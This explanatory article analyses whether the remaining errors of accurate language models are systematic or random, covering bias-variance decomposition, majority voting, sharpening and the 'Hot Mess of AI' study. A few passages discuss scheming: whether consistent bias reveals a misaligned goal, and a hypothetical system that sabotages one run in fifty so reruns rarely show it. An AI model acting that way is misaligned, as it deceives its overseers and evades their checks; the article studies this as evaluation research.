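# Whether the residual errors of highly accurate AI systems are systematic or random

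## What makes an error systematic or random

The residual errors of an AI system are the mistakes it still makes on a kind of task where its accuracy is already high, such as the 5% or 1% of test questions that a language model gets wrong. A systematic error recurs when the same system is asked the same question again, while a random (or stochastic) error appears in only some runs of a question. The distinction matters mainly because the remedies differ. Asking several times and taking the most common answer can remove random errors, though it uses more computation. Systematic errors remain, and fixing them requires better training, outside information or a checker that does not share the fault.

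Language models can make both kinds of error because they do not give one fixed answer. A model writes its answer in small pieces called tokens and draws each one from a probability distribution, so two runs of the same prompt can diverge early and end in different answers. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, notes that models are unusual to study because, unlike human examinees, they can answer the same question any number of times without remembering earlier attempts.

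### Two systems with the same score

Two systems can get the same average score on a test of 100 questions but fail in different ways. System A always fails the same five questions and always gets the others right. System B has a 5% chance of failing each question in each run. In a single run, A scores 95 and B scores 95 on average.

Suppose each system now answers every question five times, with each answer scored as right or wrong, and we take the majority. A still errs on 5% of the test. B errs only when at least three of its five independent attempts are wrong. The probability of that is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵, or about 0.12%, so majority voting cuts B's errors by a factor of more than forty.

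A single run cannot show whether a system is A or B, because when every result is 1 or 0, the variance within a run depends only on the score. For any system with 95% accuracy, it is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. Wang splits this total into data variance, which comes from some questions being harder than others, and prediction variance, which comes from the system giving different answers to the same question. The whole 0.0475 is data variance for A and prediction variance for B, but one run shows only the sum. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a paper on benchmarks graded by a language model, reaches the same conclusion for a more elaborate model of a score ("a single-run design cannot compute its own noise floor") and therefore uses three runs.

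Repeating the whole test and recording only the totals would help somewhat. A would score 95 each time, while B's totals would vary with a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. But Wang finds that the spread of a few totals can be quite inaccurate as a measure of this noise, and that the results of individual questions measure it much better.

### Success rate, bias and variance

Let p be the fraction of a very large number of runs in which the system answers a given question correctly. A's questions have p = 1 or p = 0, and all of B's have p = 0.95. Real questions can lie anywhere in between, so "systematic" and "random" are the two ends of a scale. A finite number of runs can't prove that a question is exactly at the systematic end, because a question with p = 0.05 still produces thirty failures in a row about one time in five.

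The bias-variance decomposition, a standard tool of statistics, turns this scale into a sum of two parts. Score a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, with 1 as the target. The squared error of an attempt is then 0 or 1, and its average over runs is 1 − p. The average result is p, which misses the target by 1 − p. The square of that miss, (1 − p)², is the squared bias: the error that remains after averaging the results of many runs. (The word has nothing to do with prejudice here.) The results also scatter around their average, and for a quantity that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the variance is p(1 − p). The parts add up exactly:

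(1 − p)² + p(1 − p) = (1 − p)(1 − p + p) = 1 − p

For a whole test, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, add up the variance over all questions and divide it by the total error. They call the result error-incoherence, and they measured it in several reasoning models. With right-or-wrong results it is

error-incoherence = Σ p(1 − p) / Σ (1 − p)

This fraction, the error-incoherence, is the probability that a randomly chosen failed attempt would succeed if rerun. A question with success rate p produces failed attempts in proportion to 1 − p, and a new attempt at that question succeeds with probability p, so averaging over the failures gives the fraction above. Error-incoherence is 0 for A and 0.95 for B.

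The same reading suggests an estimate that takes little computation: run the test once, rerun each failed question once and count the recoveries. A system with 95% accuracy fails only about five questions on a 100-question test, so the estimate is crude. Rerunning those five many times measures their success rates more precisely but reveals little about the system's other weaknesses, because five questions are a small sample of them.

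The table adds a much weaker system C, which answers each question correctly 60% of the time. All figures are averages per question.

| System | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: fails the same 5 of 100 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| B: fails each question 5% of the time | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | 0.95 |
| C: fails each question 40% of the time | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.60 |

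### More than one way to be wrong

Right-or-wrong scoring does not record which wrong answer a system gave. Suppose a system picks the correct option on a four-option question in 40% of runs. The other 60% might all go to the same wrong option, or they might spread evenly over the three wrong ones. The success rate is the same in both cases, but taking the most frequent answer over many runs fails in the first, where the wrong option leads by 60 to 40, and succeeds in the second, where the correct option leads each wrong option by 40 to 20.

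The Brier version of the decomposition keeps this information. It treats each answer as a list of numbers, one per option (1 for the chosen option and 0 for the rest, or a probability for each). Squared bias is the squared distance between the average list and the correct one, and variance is the average squared distance between individual runs and that average. In the example, the total error is 1.2 in both cases. When the wrong answers all fall on one option, squared bias is 0.72, variance is 0.48, and error-incoherence is 0.4. When they scatter, squared bias is 0.48, variance is 0.72, and error-incoherence is 0.6.

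The two scorings can divide the same error differently. If a system is always wrong but spreads its answers evenly over the three wrong options, right-or-wrong scoring counts all of its error as bias, since no rerun succeeds. The Brier version attributes a third of the error to variance, because the system's answer changes between runs.

Hägele and colleagues base their main results for multiple-choice tests on the cross-entropy version, which uses the probabilities that a system assigns to the options. The error of a run is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct option. The average answer is a geometric mean, computed by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities over runs, converting them back and rescaling them to sum to 1. The bias term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the correct answer to this average, which measures how far apart the two probability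 distributions are. The variance term is the mean divergence from the average to the individual runs. Because a run that put zero probability on the correct option would have infinite error, Hägele and colleagues first add a tiny constant (10⁻¹²) to every probability.

Under either extension, error-incoherence does not generally equal the share of failures that a rerun would fix. In the four-option example, a rerun succeeds with probability 0.4 in both cases, but the Brier figures differ. Likewise, an error-incoherence of 0.9 computed from cross-entropy does not mean that nine in ten failures would disappear on a second try.

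Several people have decomposed the plain error rate directly. *Ensembles of Random Sphere Cover Classifiers* (2014) describes the best-known scheme, by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos. It takes a system's most frequent answer as its "main prediction". Bias is 0 if the main prediction is right and 1 if it is wrong, and variance is the probability of departing from it. A departure from a right main prediction adds an error, while a departure from a wrong one can remove an error, so variance is added to the sum on some questions and subtracted on others.

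Take two questions with success rates of 0.9 and 0.1 and only two possible answers each. The average error is 0.5, but the average bias of 0.5 and average variance of 0.1 add up to 0.6. With three or more options, even subtracting variance from bias on the question usually answered wrong is inexact, because a departure from one wrong answer may land on another. Hägele and colleagues therefore report bias and variance for this 0/1 version but compute no error-incoherence from it. Several rival 0/1 decompositions exist, and *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) describes which measures of error split into a clean sum as an open question.

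### What changes from run to run

A model's success rate on a question is defined only once we choose what may vary between runs, so the same error can be systematic with respect to one source of variation and random with respect to another. In the classical use of the decomposition, statisticians retrain the model on different data or from a different random start, and an error counts as variance if some of the retrained models avoid it. Hägele and colleagues instead keep one trained model and vary the random sampling of its output and, on their multiple-choice tests, the worked examples placed before the question. Wang's longer list of possible sources includes prompt format, sampling settings, the method of extracting the final answer, the random seed used in training, and the number of training steps.

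An evaluator can also hold almost everything fixed between runs, for example by setting the temperature to zero. Temperature controls how freely a model departs from its most probable next token, and at zero the model always takes that token. Errors then largely repeat because of the setting. System B, run this way, could show a fixed set of failures like System A's, but the setting would be what kept them stable.

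Wording has a similar effect. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that repeating a fixed prompt to a model that grades other models' answers measures only sampling noise, while anyone who deploys such a grader commits to one phrasing and to whatever effect it has on the grades.

*Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) describes two versions of the language model Llama 3 that gave the same wrong answer to a question about a pregnant patient and Lyme disease. A standard test would have recorded identical errors. But when the researchers shuffled the order of the answer options, one version switched between answers, while the other always chose tetracycline, which carries known risks in pregnancy.

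They also found the pattern of A and B in whole test scores. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, Llama2-13B-Chat and Llama3-8B-Instruct both scored close to 35%, and the standard deviation of each score when the options were shuffled was less than half a point. Yet Llama2-13B-Chat changed its answer on 61% of the questions and Llama3-8B-Instruct on 31%. The models picked the option to which they assigned the highest probability, without random sampling, so the changes came from the prompts alone. Both models are small, old and far below 95% accuracy, so these percentages should not be applied to current systems. The results still show that a total score can stay stable while many individual answers change.

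Newer models are still sensitive to how a question is written. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) added typos or extra spaces to test questions, or paraphrased them, without changing the correct answers. They then divided the variance in right-or-wrong results into a part due to stable differences between questions and a part due to changes in how the same question was written. The second part made up about half of the variance for most of the openly available models and more than a quarter for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

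They ran each wording only once, so the within-question part of that result can include sampling noise, and they treat it as an upper bound on the effect of wording. Some alterations also lower accuracy, so part of the apparent instability under typos comes from the task being harder. The most damaging word-level change lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by an average of 6.5 percentage points over six benchmarks, compared with 0.4 for the worst paraphrase.

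The material a question refers to can vary too. *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu et al., 2026) tested models on questions about mortgage applications, with two different sets of documents for each question-answer pair. It measured the ratio of how often a model failed on the second set after failing on the first to how often it failed on the second after succeeding on the first. A ratio of 1 would mean the two failures were independent. The ratio was 10.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 6.8 for GPT-5.5, and the lowest for any model was 3.0. Toles and colleagues conclude that the overwhelming majority of errors come from false beliefs in the model.

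That seems somewhat too strong. Gemini made 129 errors in 564 attempts, and at that error rate a ratio of 10.7 implies that roughly three in four failures recurred with the other documents, while a quarter did not. A recurring failure shows that a question is hard for the model, but the cause could be either a false belief or a calculation the model usually gets wrong.

Parts of the system may also add variation. When Ganesh and colleagues let models look up Wikipedia passages before answering, the models made fewer errors overall. But many previously persistent errors became unstable, because small changes in wording led the search component to fetch different documents.

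### Share, amount and purpose

Error-incoherence is the share of a system's error that comes from variance, so a system can have both higher error-incoherence and more bias than another. In the table, system C has an error-incoherence of 0.60 and system A has 0, so C's errors are "more random". But C also has more than three times as much squared bias as A, because it makes eight times as many errors. Error-incoherence alone is therefore not enough to determine how much error would remain after unlimited averaging, which depends on the amount of bias.

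A critical LessWrong post, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, gives the opposite example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, which would count as extremely incoherent although it hardly ever errs. Hägele and colleagues do say in their summary that they care about what errors look like rather than how often they occur. The word "incoherence" is still confusing, and one of the paper's authors, replying under the post, preferred "cross-sample error-consistency". In that reply, the author separated this quantity from two others that people also call coherence, which are how few errors a model makes and whether the errors within a single long answer are consistent with one another.

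The second dispute is about what a repeated error reveals about a system's aims. Hägele and colleagues associate bias with misalignment, the consistent pursuit of a goal that the developers did not intend. The critical post objects that bias from a lack of ability differs from bias from a lack of propensity, and that a broken model that always prints the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, accepts this description of the broken model but maintains that a system scheming against its users would show up as bias, because it would consistently produce an outcome nobody asked for.

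Both can be right, because it is easier to infer repeated errors from a wrong goal than a wrong goal from repeated errors. A system that pursues a wrong goal in every run will repeat its errors wherever that goal conflicts with the task. But repeated errors have many other causes, including a gap in knowledge, a popular myth in the training data, or a wrong answer key. Randomness also doesn't rule out a purpose. A system that sabotaged one run in fifty, depending on how its sampled reasoning happened to go, would have a 98% success rate on the question, and a rerun would nearly always show no error.

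## What theory predicts as accuracy rises

Systems A and B are two extremes with the same accuracy, so accuracy alone is not enough to predict how many residual errors will recur. The prediction also requires an assumption about either how success rates vary across questions or how training changes them.

### What accuracy leaves open

Accuracy does put a ceiling on error-incoherence. Write μ for accuracy and ρ for the correlation between the results of two runs on the same question, each scored 1 or 0. Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, gives formulas for the two parts of the variance that Wang distinguishes: data variance is ρμ(1 − μ), and prediction variance is (1 − ρ)μ(1 − μ). Dividing the prediction variance by the average error, 1 − μ, gives

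error-incoherence = μ(1 − ρ)

Since ρ lies between 0 and 1 here, error-incoherence cannot exceed accuracy. System C, with 60% accuracy, is at its ceiling of 0.60, while a system with 95% accuracy can have an error-incoherence anywhere from 0 to 0.95. Under right-or-wrong scoring, error-incoherence may therefore rise as a model improves simply because the ceiling has risen. Comparing values of ρ avoids this problem.

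To see what lies between the extremes, suppose the success rates follow a Beta distribution. This is a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, with density proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1). When a and b are both small, most questions lie close to 0 or close to 1. When both are large, the success rates cluster around their average. The averages needed here are standard results:

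average of p = a/(a + b)

average of p² = a(a + 1) / [(a + b)(a + b + 1)]

Subtracting the second from the first gives the average variance per question, ab / [(a + b)(a + b + 1)]. The average error is b/(a + b). Dividing the variance by the error leaves

error-incoherence = a/(a + b + 1)

At 95% accuracy, a is 0.95 × (a + b), so only the sum a + b can vary. With a + b = 0.2, error-incoherence is about 0.16. Around 91% of the questions have a success rate above 0.99, about 2% have a rate below 0.01, and the other 7% lie in between. This system resembles A, and a rerun would fix roughly one failure in six. With a + b = 10, error-incoherence is about 0.86. About 96% of the questions have a success rate above 0.8, and only about 3 in 10,000 have a rate below 0.5. The system has some chance of failing nearly every question, but there are hardly any that it usually fails.

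The formula also shows that the same gain in accuracy can raise error-incoherence by very different amounts. Take a system with a = b = 1, whose success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Its accuracy is 50% and its error-incoherence is one third. Raising a to 19 brings accuracy to 95% and error-incoherence to 0.90. Lowering b to 1/19 instead also brings accuracy to 95%, but error-incoherence only to 0.49. The results differ because lowering b leaves about 3.6% of questions with a success rate below one half, while raising a leaves only two in a million.

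The parameter a also determines how much repeated attempts help when someone can recognise a correct answer. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) fits Beta distributions to several language models' results on repeated attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves that the gains follow a power law exactly when the density of success rates behaves like a power of p near zero. For a Beta distribution, the share of questions still unsolved after k attempts falls roughly as k^(−a) for large k, which follows from a more general formula in *More Bang for the Buck* (2026). With a = 0.19, as in the first 95% system, doubling the number of attempts solves only about 12% of the remaining questions. After ten attempts, 3% of the test is still unsolved by that system, compared with about two questions in a million for the system with a = 9.5.

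The Beta distribution is a convenient choice, but it cannot represent, for example, a small cluster of questions with accuracy 0.2 and a large one with accuracy 0.97. Liu assumes no particular shape and works out every voting result compatible with a given accuracy and ρ, when the right answer needs more than half the votes. With unlimited votes, Liu's formulas give an accuracy between 93.4% and 96.6% for the first 95% system, and between 97.9% and 100% for the second. So two runs per question on a large enough test can show whether voting would help much, but not exactly how much.

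### The limit of majority voting

With enough samples, a majority vote returns the system's most likely answer, whether or not it is correct. To see why, suppose that one answer to a question, x*, is more likely than any other, and let γ be the difference between its probability and the runner-up's. If the system answers the question n times independently, the vote lead of x* over a given rival rises by 1 each time the system answers x*, falls by 1 each time it gives the rival answer, and otherwise stays the same.

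The final lead is a sum of n independent terms between −1 and 1, each with an average of at least γ. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far such a sum strays from its average, shows that the lead is zero or negative with probability at most e^(−nγ²/2). Adding up this probability over all rivals gives, for m possible answers,

P(the vote does not return x*) ≤ (m − 1) × e^(−nγ²/2)

*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) states the bound in this form. It goes to zero as n grows, so the vote settles on x*. If x* is correct, the vote ends up right, and if x* is wrong, the vote ends up wrong. For a whole test without exact ties, it follows that

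accuracy with unlimited votes = share of questions whose correct answer is the most likely one

*Inference Scaling Laws* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) proves this for language models and shows that expected accuracy approaches the limit exponentially fast. An answer's probability here is the sum of the probabilities of all the chains of reasoning that lead to it.

How quickly the vote settles depends heavily on the lead. In the earlier four-option example with scattered wrong answers, the lead γ is 0.2, and the bound guarantees an error rate below 1% with 286 votes. With a lead of 0.02, the same guarantee requires a hundred times as many. Fewer votes usually suffice because the bound is cautious, but a question with two almost equally likely answers can still look random over a very large number of votes.

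If there are only two possible answers, the correct one is more likely exactly when p, the chance that a single run is right, is above one half. This special case is Condorcet's jury theorem, originally a result about people voting on a yes-or-no question, and *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) gives a proof. When p is below one half, adding votes makes the majority less likely to be right. *Odds Law* (2026) gives an upper bound of e^(−2n(½−p)²) on the chance that a majority of n runs is right. At p = 0.2, a single run is right 20% of the time, but a majority vote of 25 runs is right at most about 1% of the time.

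In *Extending Test-Time Scaling*, Yu, Tan and colleagues (2025) found such a case when they ran Gemini 2.5 Pro on problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the third problem, the model gave the answer 2 more often than the correct answer, 4. As they raised the number of votes towards 30, accuracy on this problem kept falling, while on the first and fifth problems it rose and then levelled off. They ran only five trials per problem, so the exact curve is unreliable, but its direction matches the theorem's prediction.

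### A test of 1,000 questions

An example with right-or-wrong answers shows how voting changes the mix of errors. Suppose a system misses 20 hard questions 80% of the time and the other 980 questions 3% of the time. On average, one run produces 20 × 0.8 = 16 errors on the hard questions and 980 × 0.03 = 29.4 on the rest. The system's accuracy is about 95.5%, and its error-incoherence is 0.70.

| Votes per question | Errors on the 20 hard questions | Errors on the other 980 | Total errors | Share on the hard questions |
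|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0 | 29.4 | 45.4 | 35% |
| 3 | 17.9 | 2.6 | 20.5 | 87% |
| 5 | 18.8 | 0.3 | 19.1 | 99% |
| 7 | 19.3 | 0.03 | 19.4 | 99.9% |
| Unlimited | 20 | 0 | 20 | 100% |

Five votes remove more than half of the errors, and almost all the remaining errors are on the 20 hard questions. Adding more votes after that lowers accuracy slightly, because almost no errors are left to correct on the other 980 questions, and on the hard ones extra votes make it less likely that the right answer a single run sometimes gives will win.

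Someone who sees only the final, voted answers would therefore measure an accuracy of 98.1% and an error-incoherence of 0.07. The system would look more accurate and its errors far more systematic, although the underlying model is the same. This matters for commercial systems that may sample several answers internally before showing one.

Voting also differs from averaging in that it can increase bias. When Hägele and colleagues averaged the probabilities from several runs, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of runs and the bias did not change, as theory requires. A vote instead produces a single answer. In the example, voting over five runs cuts the total variance from 31.7 to 1.3 but raises the total squared bias from 13.7 to 17.8, because the system now gets each hard question wrong 94% of the time instead of 80%.

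A reliable checker could do much better with the same five runs. If it recognises a correct answer whenever one appears, a hard question stays unsolved only when all five runs fail, which has a probability of 0.8⁵, or 33%. That leaves about 6.6 errors instead of 19.1. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) makes the general point that choosing the best of several answers helps whenever there is any chance of a correct one, while voting helps only if the correct answer is the most likely one. A second model might also help if it fails on different questions.

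Liu proves that accuracy and ρ alone guarantee a gain from three votes exactly when ρ is below 1 − 1/(2μ). Since error-incoherence equals μ(1 − ρ), this condition is equivalent to an error-incoherence above one half, which means a failed attempt is more likely than not to succeed on a rerun. Below one half, three votes may help or hurt.

Liu's experiments with small models on yes-or-no questions support the claim that a model's accuracy doesn't determine how much it gains from voting. On a task about whether a sentence answers a question, Phi-4-mini at a high temperature was 0.86 percentage points less accurate than Llama 3.1-8B at a low temperature when each answered once, but 1.04 points more accurate after five votes. Voting removed some of the random errors that had lowered Phi-4-mini's single-answer accuracy.

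### Which errors training removes first

As developers train better models, they might remove the consistent mistakes first and leave occasional slips, which would raise error-incoherence. One reason to expect this is that a consistent mistake causes an error every time the question comes up, so it gives training more to correct.

In a toy model, a single adjustable number z sets the success rate on one question through p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If training raises the logarithm of the probability of the correct answer, as ordinary training on example answers does, it pushes z upward with strength 1 − p. The push is 0.98 for a consistent mistake (p = 0.02) and 0.03 for an occasional slip (p = 0.97), so the consistent mistake receives more than thirty times as much correction.

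In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model tries a question and training reinforces the attempts that earn a reward. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the push on z is p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5 and falls to zero at p = 0 and p = 1. A model that never finds the right answer gets no reward to learn from. Questions with middling success rates should therefore improve first, leaving some that the model almost always gets wrong and others that it rarely gets wrong. This calculation covers only the direct effect of training on each question. Real models share parameters across questions, so learning one thing can fix or break another.

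Hägele and colleagues found the first pattern in a controlled setting. They trained models of different sizes to imitate, step by step, a procedure that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models grew larger, their errors shrank, and their bias fell much faster than their variance. This result comes from one artificial task with many small steps, where slips can accumulate, so it may not carry over to a test of separate questions.

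One kind of consistent mistake would remain even with more training. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the model's average deviation from its training objective and the deviation of that objective from what the developers intended. As models improve, the first part may go to zero along with the variance, but the second stays, and the researchers worry that it would then make up most of the error. For instance, if a myth appears repeatedly in the training data, a better-trained model will reproduce it more reliably.

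### The sharpening account

Training can also act on a model much as voting does. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, ask how a model can improve by training on its own outputs without outside feedback, since such training cannot give the model new information. They explain the improvement as sharpening, in which training moves probability towards the responses the model is already most certain of. In the version they analyse, certainty is the log-probability the model assigns to the whole response. They call a model (ε, δ)-sharpened if, for all but a fraction ε of prompts, it puts at least 1 − δ of its probability on the original model's most likely response.

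A model needs training to produce its most probable response because, although computing the probability of a given response is easy, finding the most probable one among all possible sequences of tokens can be intractable. One method that Huang and colleagues study draws many responses to each prompt, keeps the most probable one and trains the model to produce it. Another uses reinforcement learning to maximise the log-probability of responses, minus a penalty of strength β for departing from the original model. The exact solution to this second problem raises each original probability to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales the results to sum to 1.

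If each answer in the 1,000-question test counts as one response and each question has only two possible answers, the method with β = 1 squares the probabilities. The chance of a right answer falls from 0.2 to 0.04/(0.04 + 0.64), or 0.06, on a hard question and rises from 0.97 to 0.999 on the others. A single run of the sharpened model makes about 20 errors, 95% of them on the hard questions, and error-incoherence falls from 0.70 to 0.10. Sharpening reduces variance by making answers consistently correct on 980 questions and consistently wrong on the other 20, so one run now gives roughly the same result as five votes did before.

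Whether sharpening raises accuracy depends on how often the model's most probable response is right. Huang and colleagues assume that it tends to be. To support this assumption, they drew 50 responses per question from seven models on six tasks and kept the most probable. This often beat greedy decoding (running the model at temperature zero). For Phi-3.5-Mini on a set of mathematics problems, correct responses had noticeably higher probability than incorrect ones. These are tendencies across many questions, so a wrong response could still be the most probable one on particular questions.

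The most likely response also may not contain the most likely answer. Suppose a model reaches a wrong answer by one chain of reasoning with probability 0.08 and the right answer by thirty different chains with probability 0.02 each. The right answer has a total probability of 0.6 and would win a vote among many samples, but the most likely response is wrong. Sharpening the model towards its most likely response would therefore cause an error that voting avoids. Training on the answers that win votes would prevent this, but it would still reinforce every wrong answer that wins.

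Sampling also limits the process. If the favoured response has a probability of one in a thousand, a developer needs roughly a thousand samples to find it. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples needed grows with the average of one over this probability, although reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual responses can sometimes avoid this limit. Once the favoured response has a probability above one half, greedy decoding always finds it, so further sharpening does not change the output at temperature zero.

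Most importantly, the account applies only to training without outside feedback. When developers reward correct answers using an answer key or software tests, training pushes p up from 0.2, so the model would improve on the 20 hard questions instead of getting worse. It would remain stuck only on questions it almost never answers correctly. How much a current model's training resembles sharpening is therefore an empirical question.

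### Observations that would separate the accounts

The clearest evidence would come from running the same questions many times at each stage of training. The most informative questions are those that an early version gets right in perhaps 20% of runs and gets wrong in the same way in most of the others. If training sharpens the model's output towards its most common answer, success on these questions should fall towards zero even as overall accuracy rises. If training removes consistent mistakes first, success on these questions should rise, and later versions should fail mainly on questions they usually get right.

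Voting offers another test. One run of a sharpened model should be about as accurate as a vote over many runs of its predecessor, and further voting should add little. The sharpened model should also solve fewer questions than its predecessor when both get hundreds of attempts and a reliable checker, because sharpening makes rare correct answers rarer. If the remaining errors are mostly slips, voting should instead remove a growing share of them. The gains from voting eventually level off for every model, so a plateau in one model does not distinguish the accounts.

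Trends in error-incoherence alone are weaker evidence. A fall as accuracy rises fits sharpening, but wrong answer keys would also produce one, because they cause errors that recur however good the model is, and these make up more of the total as real mistakes disappear. A rise fits the removal of consistent mistakes, but the higher ceiling could also cause it. Sharpening and the removal of consistent mistakes might both happen, on different questions. When Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models of increasing size on general-knowledge questions, error-incoherence fell on the easy questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest, although the trend on the hardest was noisy.

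## Measuring bias and variance in reasoning models

The Qwen3 comparison is one of several experiments in which Hägele and colleagues split the errors of reasoning models into bias and variance. Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The team did the work in the summer of 2025 through a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic. The work started a long dispute on the web forum LessWrong about the measurements and what they imply about future AI systems.

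### Models, tasks and repeated runs

The main models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the openly available Qwen3 family in sizes up to 32 billion parameters. All date from 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

Hägele and colleagues gave these models two multiple-choice tests, GPQA for difficult science and MMLU for general knowledge. They used 100 questions from each MMLU subject, or 5,700 in total. They also used the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified, in which a model must fix a reported fault in real software and unit tests (small automatic checks) show whether the fix works. Finally, they gave the models safety questionnaires, with questions such as whether the model would accept changes to its training objective.

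Each model answered each question at least 30 times. On GPQA and MMLU, the 30 runs came from ten different sets of worked examples placed before the question, with three runs for each set, so an error that one set triggers every time counts as variance. On the other tasks, all runs of a question used the same prompt.

The researchers checked whether 30 runs were enough by collecting 100 answers per GPQA question from o3-mini and re-estimating bias and variance from random subsets. The estimates for the whole test stabilized at around 30 runs. Estimates for single questions did not always stabilize, because a rare answer may need many more runs to appear. The results therefore describe groups of questions better than individual ones.

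In the main multiple-choice results, the three commercial models gave a probability for each option instead of picking one, which let them express doubt. A model that answers "50% A, 50% B" every time has some error but no variance, whereas one that picks A half the time and B half the time has a lot of variance. The same patterns appeared when the models gave ordinary one-letter answers.

The SWE-bench analysis applied the right-or-wrong decomposition to individual unit tests, each scored as passed or failed. A run that reached 250 messages or one hour was counted as having made no changes. This rule could add variance on long tasks, because some runs may hit a limit while others finish.

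Throughout, Hägele and colleagues assume that the answer keys contain no mistakes, which would otherwise add to the measured bias.

### Errors on questions that take longer

For their main result, the researchers sorted the questions by how much reasoning a model wrote on average, divided them into equal groups and computed error-incoherence for each group. Error-incoherence rose with reasoning length on GPQA, on SWE-bench (where they counted actions instead of tokens) and on the safety questions they plotted. On SWE-bench, o3-mini had the lowest error-incoherence on short tasks and the steepest rise, while o4-mini started higher and rose less. On GPQA, Qwen3 models of all sizes had nearly the same error-incoherence and rate of increase, even though the larger ones were more accurate.

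Models mostly reason for longer on questions they find hard, and accuracy fell as reasoning length rose. A commenter on LessWrong user RobertM's critical post, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, therefore called the result trivially obvious. The commenter argued that models make more mistakes on harder tasks and that there is no reason to expect more consistent misalignment, so variance must make up a larger share of the error.

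This treats every mistake as variance, but a hard question can produce the same mistake in every run. On GPQA, bias and variance both rose with reasoning length, but variance rose faster. A fall in error-incoherence would have been no more surprising, because lower accuracy lowers its maximum under right-or-wrong scoring.

The evidence from the safety questionnaires is weaker. Hägele and colleagues left the question sets that showed no noticeable trend out of their detailed plots of the multiple-choice version. For the open-ended version, they converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and measured how widely the embeddings of 30 answers scattered. The scatter generally grew with reasoning length. But these questions have no correct answer, so the result shows how much the answers vary, not how error divides into bias and variance.

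Answers to such questions can also vary for reasons that have little to do with reliability. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) note that the question may be ambiguous or the model may have no preference between the options. They cite an experiment that forced models to choose which country's citizens to save. The choices varied, but when other researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time. Something similar may explain an example from Hägele and colleagues in which Sonnet 4, asked about being disconnected, switches between two answers in almost every run. They chose this example because it had one of the highest variances in the dataset.

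### Long and short attempts at the same question

Hägele and colleagues separated reasoning length from difficulty by splitting each question's runs at their median length, so that both halves contained the same questions. On GPQA, the longer half had much higher error-incoherence for the commercial models and for Qwen3, while accuracy was about the same in both halves. On SWE-bench, the half with more actions also had higher error-incoherence, with a similar score.

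If one attempt at a question runs unusually long and fails, another long attempt is relatively likely to give a different answer. This is the most informative result in the study, because neither harder questions nor lower accuracy can explain it.

The cause is less clear. One critic on LessWrong accepts the correlation but argues that it may have nothing to do with the models. For many questions, a short chain of plausible reasoning can support only one or two of the options, while a long chain can support more. Long attempts would then produce more varied answers whichever model wrote them. The median split can't rule this out, because it compares attempts at the same question but doesn't control for which answers a chain of a given length could justify.

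The objection matters for the claim that long reasoning makes models erratic, but less for deciding whether to rerun a failed attempt, because long attempts are less repeatable under either explanation.

Another LessWrong author suggests that models lose track of important information. A programming agent may read a requirement at the start of a task but stop taking it into account after thousands of tokens of other work. The author predicts that this accounts for most of the measured effect, and proposes testing it by reinserting the important information into failed runs just before the decision and counting how many failures disappear. The post reports no results from this test. The idea seems more plausible for SWE-bench, where a run can include hundreds of messages, than for a multiple-choice question that fits in a paragraph.

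A separate experiment makes it doubtful that length alone is the cause. These models have an adjustable reasoning budget, which is low, medium or high for OpenAI's models and between about 1,000 and 16,000 tokens for Sonnet 4. Larger budgets raised accuracy on GPQA and, for every model except Sonnet 4, slightly lowered error-incoherence. If extra text before the answer were enough to make answers less consistent, larger budgets should have raised error-incoherence.

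A model may instead write more because its first approach failed or two lines of reasoning conflict, and these problems could also make its final answer vary between attempts. A larger budget would lengthen the reasoning without causing these problems. Nobody in this debate has tested this explanation either.

Hägele and colleagues think larger budgets help because they leave room for models to notice and correct mistakes. To look for evidence of this, they measured how often "Wait" appeared in Qwen3's reasoning, relative to the reasoning's length. On GPQA, this frequency had no clear relation to error-incoherence. On MMLU, questions with more frequent "Wait"s had higher error-incoherence, the opposite of what we would expect if the model were successfully correcting itself, although models may write "Wait" more often when they are unsure.

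### Averaging o4-mini's answers

Hägele and colleagues ran the averaging experiment with o4-mini on GPQA. They collected 320 answers to each question, formed ten non-overlapping groups of equal size, with at most 32 answers each, and averaged the probabilities within each group. They then treated each average as a single answer and measured how much the ten averages differed. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, and bias did not change.

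Suppose bias and variance each make up half of the error of a single answer. With groups of 32 answers, variance falls by a factor of 32, so error-incoherence drops from 0.5 to 1/33, or about 0.03. Total error falls by a little less than half, and nearly all the remaining error is bias.

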